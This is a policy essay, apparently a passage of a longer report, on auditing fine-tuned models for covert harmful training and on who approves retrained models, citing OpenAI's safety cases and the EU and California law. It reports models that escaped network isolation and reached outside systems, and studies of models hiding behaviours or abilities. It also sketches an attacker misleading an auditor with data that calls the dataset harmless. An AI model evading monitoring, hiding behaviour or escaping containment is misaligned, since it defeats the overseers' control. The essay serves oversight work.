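- have other models summarise the whole dataset
- question the original and the fine-tuned model
- run a standard test of 330 harmful requests
- run the same test with the requests reworded to match patterns in the training data
- write and run Python code

The auditor could use these in any order. After about 20 turns, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explained its reasons.

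Egler and colleagues tested it on eight adversarially fine-tuned models and five benign ones. The attacks used training data that passed content moderation, and several of the resulting models looked fairly safe in an ordinary test. The benign models were trained on the Alpaca dataset, helpful conversations, questions about proteins, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. With each set of tools, the auditor examined every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of attacked models and 100 of benign ones. The whole study included over 1,400 audits.

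The table shows the share of attacks the auditor detected at two false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of benign audits that wrongly raised an alarm.

| Tools | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training examples, questions and standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
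| Training examples, questions and reworded test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The row above, plus dataset summaries | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Access to the training data greatly improves detection. The standard test alone caught fewer than a fifth of the attacks, because the auditor didn't know how to trigger the behaviour.

The 56.2% figure is less certain than it looks. Without Python the rate was 4.2%, but the two sets of tools performed almost equally at a 5% false positive rate. With 100 benign audits, a 1% false positive rate allows only one false alarm, so one or two unusually high scores can force a stricter threshold and change the result greatly. The benign audits also covered only five models.

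Repeating the audit improved detection. In one version, a further agent read the reports of ten separate audits, investigated any remaining questions and gave a final score. Using only the training examples and both models' answers to questions, this version detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. The extra cost may be acceptable for a model that many customers will use.

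### When a false alarm is correct

Some of the benign models had become less safe. The model trained on Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were neither very helpful nor coherent. Qi and others had already found that training on Alpaca can weaken refusals. When the auditor gave such a model a high score, Egler and colleagues still counted the score as a false alarm, because nobody had meant to attack the model.

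That makes sense for a company deciding whether to accuse a customer of misuse. But the owner of a training agent needs to know about damage whether or not anyone intended it, so for them some of these false alarms would be correct. The study doesn't give a separate detection rate for accidental losses, which Egler and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. They also note that a skilled auditor can often get a harmful answer out of an ordinary model. An auditor should therefore try the same requests on the reference model before blaming the fine-tuning.

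An attacker could try to mislead an auditor that reads the training data by adding examples that describe the dataset as harmless. Egler and colleagues tried to distract an auditor this way and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Have later auditors done better?

Later auditors have better tools, but researchers have tested them on different problems. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to admit it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an auditing agent an adapter like the one Yoshida later extended. The agent identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

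The 59% isn't comparable with Egler's 56.2%, because the agent could make ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right. Every model also had something to find, so the test couldn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean model. Shenoy and colleagues also tried their adapter on nine models from covert fine-tuning attacks. With five guesses, it succeeded 57.8% of the time, again without a false positive rate for clean models.

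A different test, on models that hide their abilities, did measure false alarms. The adapter reported hiding in 33.0% of answers from two models that hid their abilities and in 15.8% of answers from models that didn't. That difference might justify a closer look, but a single answer would give an overseer very little evidence.

Introspection adapters are also expensive to set up. The main one was trained using about 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour. A lab could spread that cost over thousands of later audits of the same base model. A company that adapts a few open models would need someone else to publish an adapter for each one.

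Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on written descriptions of a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. Fine-tuning jobs usually use demonstrations, so good audit results on models trained on descriptions may not carry over.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tests for poisoned training by questioning models, without access to their weights. In tests on more than 200 models, it raised few false alarms, and those that recurred came from words that ordinary fine-tuning had introduced. Knowing which tasks a model had trained on would help rule these out, which is another use for a lineage record.

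### How many alarms are real?

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if harmful jobs are rare. Suppose a company audits 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 1 in 100 is harmful. At Egler's rates, the auditor flags about 56 of the 100 harmful jobs and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 36% of the alarms are real:

share real = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f] = (0.01 × 0.562) / (0.01 × 0.562 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.36

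Here p is the share of jobs that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on p. It would be 86% if 1 job in 10 were harmful, but only 5% if 1 in 1,000 were.

It depends just as much on f, which the study could not measure precisely. One false alarm in 100 independent audits is compatible with a true rate of 5%. If f were 5% and the detection rate stayed the same, only about 10% of the alarms in the first example would be real.

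Even if only about a third of the alarms are correct, they can save a lot of work, because reviewers would examine 155 jobs instead of 10,000 and find more than half of the harmful ones. But the auditor would miss 44 harmful jobs. A job that raises no alarm still has about a 0.4% chance of being harmful, down from 1% before the audit, so a clean report is weak evidence of safety.

For a company overseeing its own training agent, p should be the share of jobs that cause a safety regression, which could be far higher than 1 in 100. More of the alarms might then be real, but nobody has measured d for this kind of damage. The company can use an alarm as a reason to run more safety tests on a model, but shouldn't let a model skip the release check because no alarm went off.

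## Who decides whether a retrained model may be used?

A named person who did not train the model should decide. At OpenAI, several senior people now share this decision for the most capable models. At a company that adapts an open model, the engineer who asked for the training may decide alone, and the law seldom requires anyone else's approval.

### What an approval covers

An approval should cover one checkpoint, one use and one set of tests. The approval of support-v8, for example, doesn't cover a quantized copy or a sales team's use of the same model with its customer database.

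Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to tie approval to a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". If the context changes, someone has to make the argument again.

It helps to write down in advance what would end an approval. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and names foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. A smaller company could use a list like this one:

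| What happens | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|
| Anyone fine-tunes, merges or quantizes the model | None for the old checkpoint; the new one starts without approval |
| The model gets new users, tools or data | Doesn't cover the new use |
| Someone changes the reasoning setting, system prompt or serving software | Suspended until the main tests have run again |
| Testers find a fault in the tests, or add prompts that the model fails | Ends |
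| A parent model or data file turns out to be faulty | Suspended until someone has tested for the same fault |
| The model causes serious harm in use | Ends |
| The expiry date passes | Ends |
| Someone copies the same files to an identical server | None |

The third row matters because a different reasoning setting or serving program can make a model much worse even though its weights stay the same, as Kaplan's and Kübler's results showed.

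An expiry date protects against changes that nobody notices, such as a new way of disguising harmful requests. Six months might suit a stable customer-service model, though no experiment supports that figure.

### Safety cases for training

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A review just before release would not have examined that model.

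OpenAI then moved part of the decision to before training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

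According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team writes an argument covering how it trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors it. For example, the team has to have both software and people check its data, and use agents to find training tasks that a model could cheat on.

Someone else then writes a dissenting report, which looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately. The training team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the training also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

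Other rules apply while the model trains:

- OpenAI keeps the transcripts of agents' work in training, evaluation and internal use in a form that nobody can alter.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.
- If a new security flaw or other problem might invalidate the safety case, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every run that depends on it.

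凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model, including as a source of training data or as a grader. A search through a model's parent models would miss a misaligned model that was used only as a grader.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes it harder for a bad run to go ahead. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. But vetoes also block more sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly blocked 10% of sound runs, together they would block about 27%.

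Real reviewers are less independent than that, because they read the same documents and work for the same company. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI put safety and research under one new vice-president in July. If the head of safety answers to someone who also wants the run to go ahead, that veto may be hard to use. The dissenting report helps because it gives every reviewer some criticism that the training team didn't write.

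The vetoes still go further than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, under which a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. When OpenAI published the September guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them.

### From research to staff use to release

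In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the stages a model goes through from training to public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The table is based on the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
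| Staff use | The internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | Training to behave as intended, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Whatever the public product allows | The same training and classifiers, plus investigations after the fact |

OpenAI calls the move to staff use a major change in risk. This stage matters most for agents that train models, because a model that can edit the company's code and use its infrastructure may also be able to change how the company trains its next model. Before staff use a model, OpenAI tests whether it gets around restrictions and replays records of work in Codex to see how it would behave. OpenAI also checks how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat, for example. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release.

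For the research stage, OpenAI has built a central system called Control Room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay comes from stored copies of the permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

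### Evidence that the procedures work

These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own rules. The best public test of them so far had a mixed result. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

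The monitoring worked, but the response was slow by the company's standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced a stricter rule in August. Staff are expected to pause the activity if an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Either this alert had lower priority or staff missed the deadline.

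The automatic pause in the September guidelines might not have helped, because someone had started looking at the alert almost immediately. The 35-second halt would have shortened only the delay after the decision to stop. OpenAI's later change addresses this failure better, because a job now stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

There is better evidence that OpenAI will accept delays. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covers. But stopping after an incident doesn't show that the reviews identify bad models beforehand. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many models the reviewers have rejected and how many approved models later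 misbehaved.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and internal use

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the leading labs' policies. The policies include conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. They typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. The companies also said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

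That comparison dates from 2025 or earlier, so it can't establish what Anthropic and Google DeepMind require today when an agent retrains a model for internal use. Evaluations at a few points in development suit a lab that trains a few large models a year. An agent that retrains an internal model every night could change it dozens of times between evaluations, unless the lab requires approval for each new checkpoint.

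Formal commitments on internal use can also be narrower than a company's practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal obligations in California and the EU, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. The November procedure applies to every frontier model that staff use, but the company can change it more easily than a law.

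### When does a modifier take on legal duties?

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. This happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether

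compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, meaning roughly one of the most advanced, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

A company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model carried systemic risk, the company also has to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model.

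The one-third figure isn't a complete safe harbour. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, notes that whether a change is significant depends on the case. A lawyer could argue that removing a powerful model's refusals changes its systemic risk, however little computing it took. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the compute test as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, and the Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

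When a modification falls below the threshold, the party responsible for the model may have had no part in the change. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible for compliance unless the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. The developer of an open model has no practical way to check what a stranger's agent did to it.

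When a lab retrains its own model, however, the Commission treats everything the lab does after the start of pretraining as part of one model's lifecycle. The lab therefore has to keep its documents current and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. Internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

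The main change in 2026 was that the Commission gained the power, from 2 August, to fine providers of general-purpose models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects those to continue. The thresholds may also change, because the Commission planned to review them in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

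California's frontier law, SB 53, counts fine-tuning differently. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model originally trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross that threshold after more than 10²⁴ further operations. According to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model.

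SB 53 is also about disasters. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the law's concerns, including death or serious injury to 50 or more people, damage of at least $1 billion, and models that evade their developer's control. A support chatbot that has started to help with invoice fraud is a much smaller problem than any of these.

A different California law is more likely to affect a small company. As summarised in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, it requires developers to publish documentation about their training data before they offer the public a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. The documentation could show where a retrained model's data came from, but not whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

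### A million times below the threshold

A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens processed. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

Guo and colleagues used LoRA to train this model on 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples, with five passes over the data. At a generous 200 tokens per example, that is 5 million tokens:

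C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁷

The job used about a millionth of the compute threshold in the EU's test, or slightly less because LoRA skips some of the calculations in full training. Yet the model's attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8%. Even if every repeat counted towards the total, an agent that ran this job once an hour would need about 114 years to reach the threshold. The original training and the LoRA job together used less than 1% of the compute in California's frontier limit.

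Even among small jobs, the one that uses more compute doesn't always do more damage. Guo's full training on 100 examples used about a fiftieth as much compute as the LoRA job and did more damage.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. The threshold is a sensible way to identify companies that have in effect built a new model, but a poor test of whether a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, so the absence of a legal duty is not evidence that a model is safe. An earlier California bill, which never became law, addressed this problem more directly. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill counted removing safeguards as a modification in its own right and provided for a separate threshold for fine-tuned models.

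### When one team trains, tests and approves

Most proposals for safety cases are for the largest developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts fine-tuning as part of development, but its proposal doesn't cover companies that build products on someone else's frontier system. At such a company, one engineer may choose the data, start the agent, run the tests and put the model into service.

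Even a careful engineer can misjudge a model they retrained. If they have promised a better chatbot by Friday, they will find it easier to believe that a drop in refusals is noise. They also tend to test for the problems they thought of while preparing the data, which are the problems they're least likely to have caused.

Large labs face this pressure too. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued that its rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. He called for the rigour of a nuclear plant, and OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026).

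Reviewers inside a company also depend on it for their jobs, and their veto offers little protection if they expect to be dismissed for using it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including a former co-lead of its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI says the three committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The three researchers deny mishandling sensitive information.

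A small company can copy the most useful part of OpenAI's procedure with little effort. The engineer writes a page on why the model is safe enough for its intended use. A colleague from outside the project gets the results directly from the testing machine and spends an hour or two trying to prove the engineer wrong. That colleague can refuse the release, and only someone senior to both of them can overrule the refusal, which they must do in writing. The head of customer support would be a reasonable reviewer, since their staff will deal with the consequences of the release.

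### How light can a review be?

Independent review takes time, and for many models it would cost more than the training. A four-hour review at $100 an hour would cost $400, which is 25 times the $16 spent on computing for Sharma and Abid's model. If every such model needed a review, the company would either stop making them or approve them without checking.

Even people who worry about severe risks often favor rules proportionate to the risk. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Amelia Glaese, said the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading labs, starts with cheap preliminary evaluations.

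For retrained models, the use is a better guide to risk than the amount of compute. One possible division is:

| Use | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Sorts internal documents into fixed categories, with no tools | Nobody, if the model passes an automatic release check |
| Answers customers but can't change their accounts | One person outside the training team |
| Issues refunds, gives medical advice or trains other models | Two people, including one responsible for whatever the model could damage |
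| Anyone can download the weights | A senior manager, after an outside review if the model is highly capable |

We think automatic approval is reasonable in the first row, because a model that can output only one of five labels can't write instructions for a weapon, even if retraining has removed all its refusals. It can still mislabel documents, but the ordinary accuracy test should catch that.

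The weakness of light review is that people find new uses for a model after it is approved. A colleague may notice that the document sorter also writes decent emails and connect it to the company's inbox. The approved list should therefore record the permitted use beside each model's hash, and the serving software should refuse requests from any other application. The colleague can use the model for email once it passes the review required for that use.
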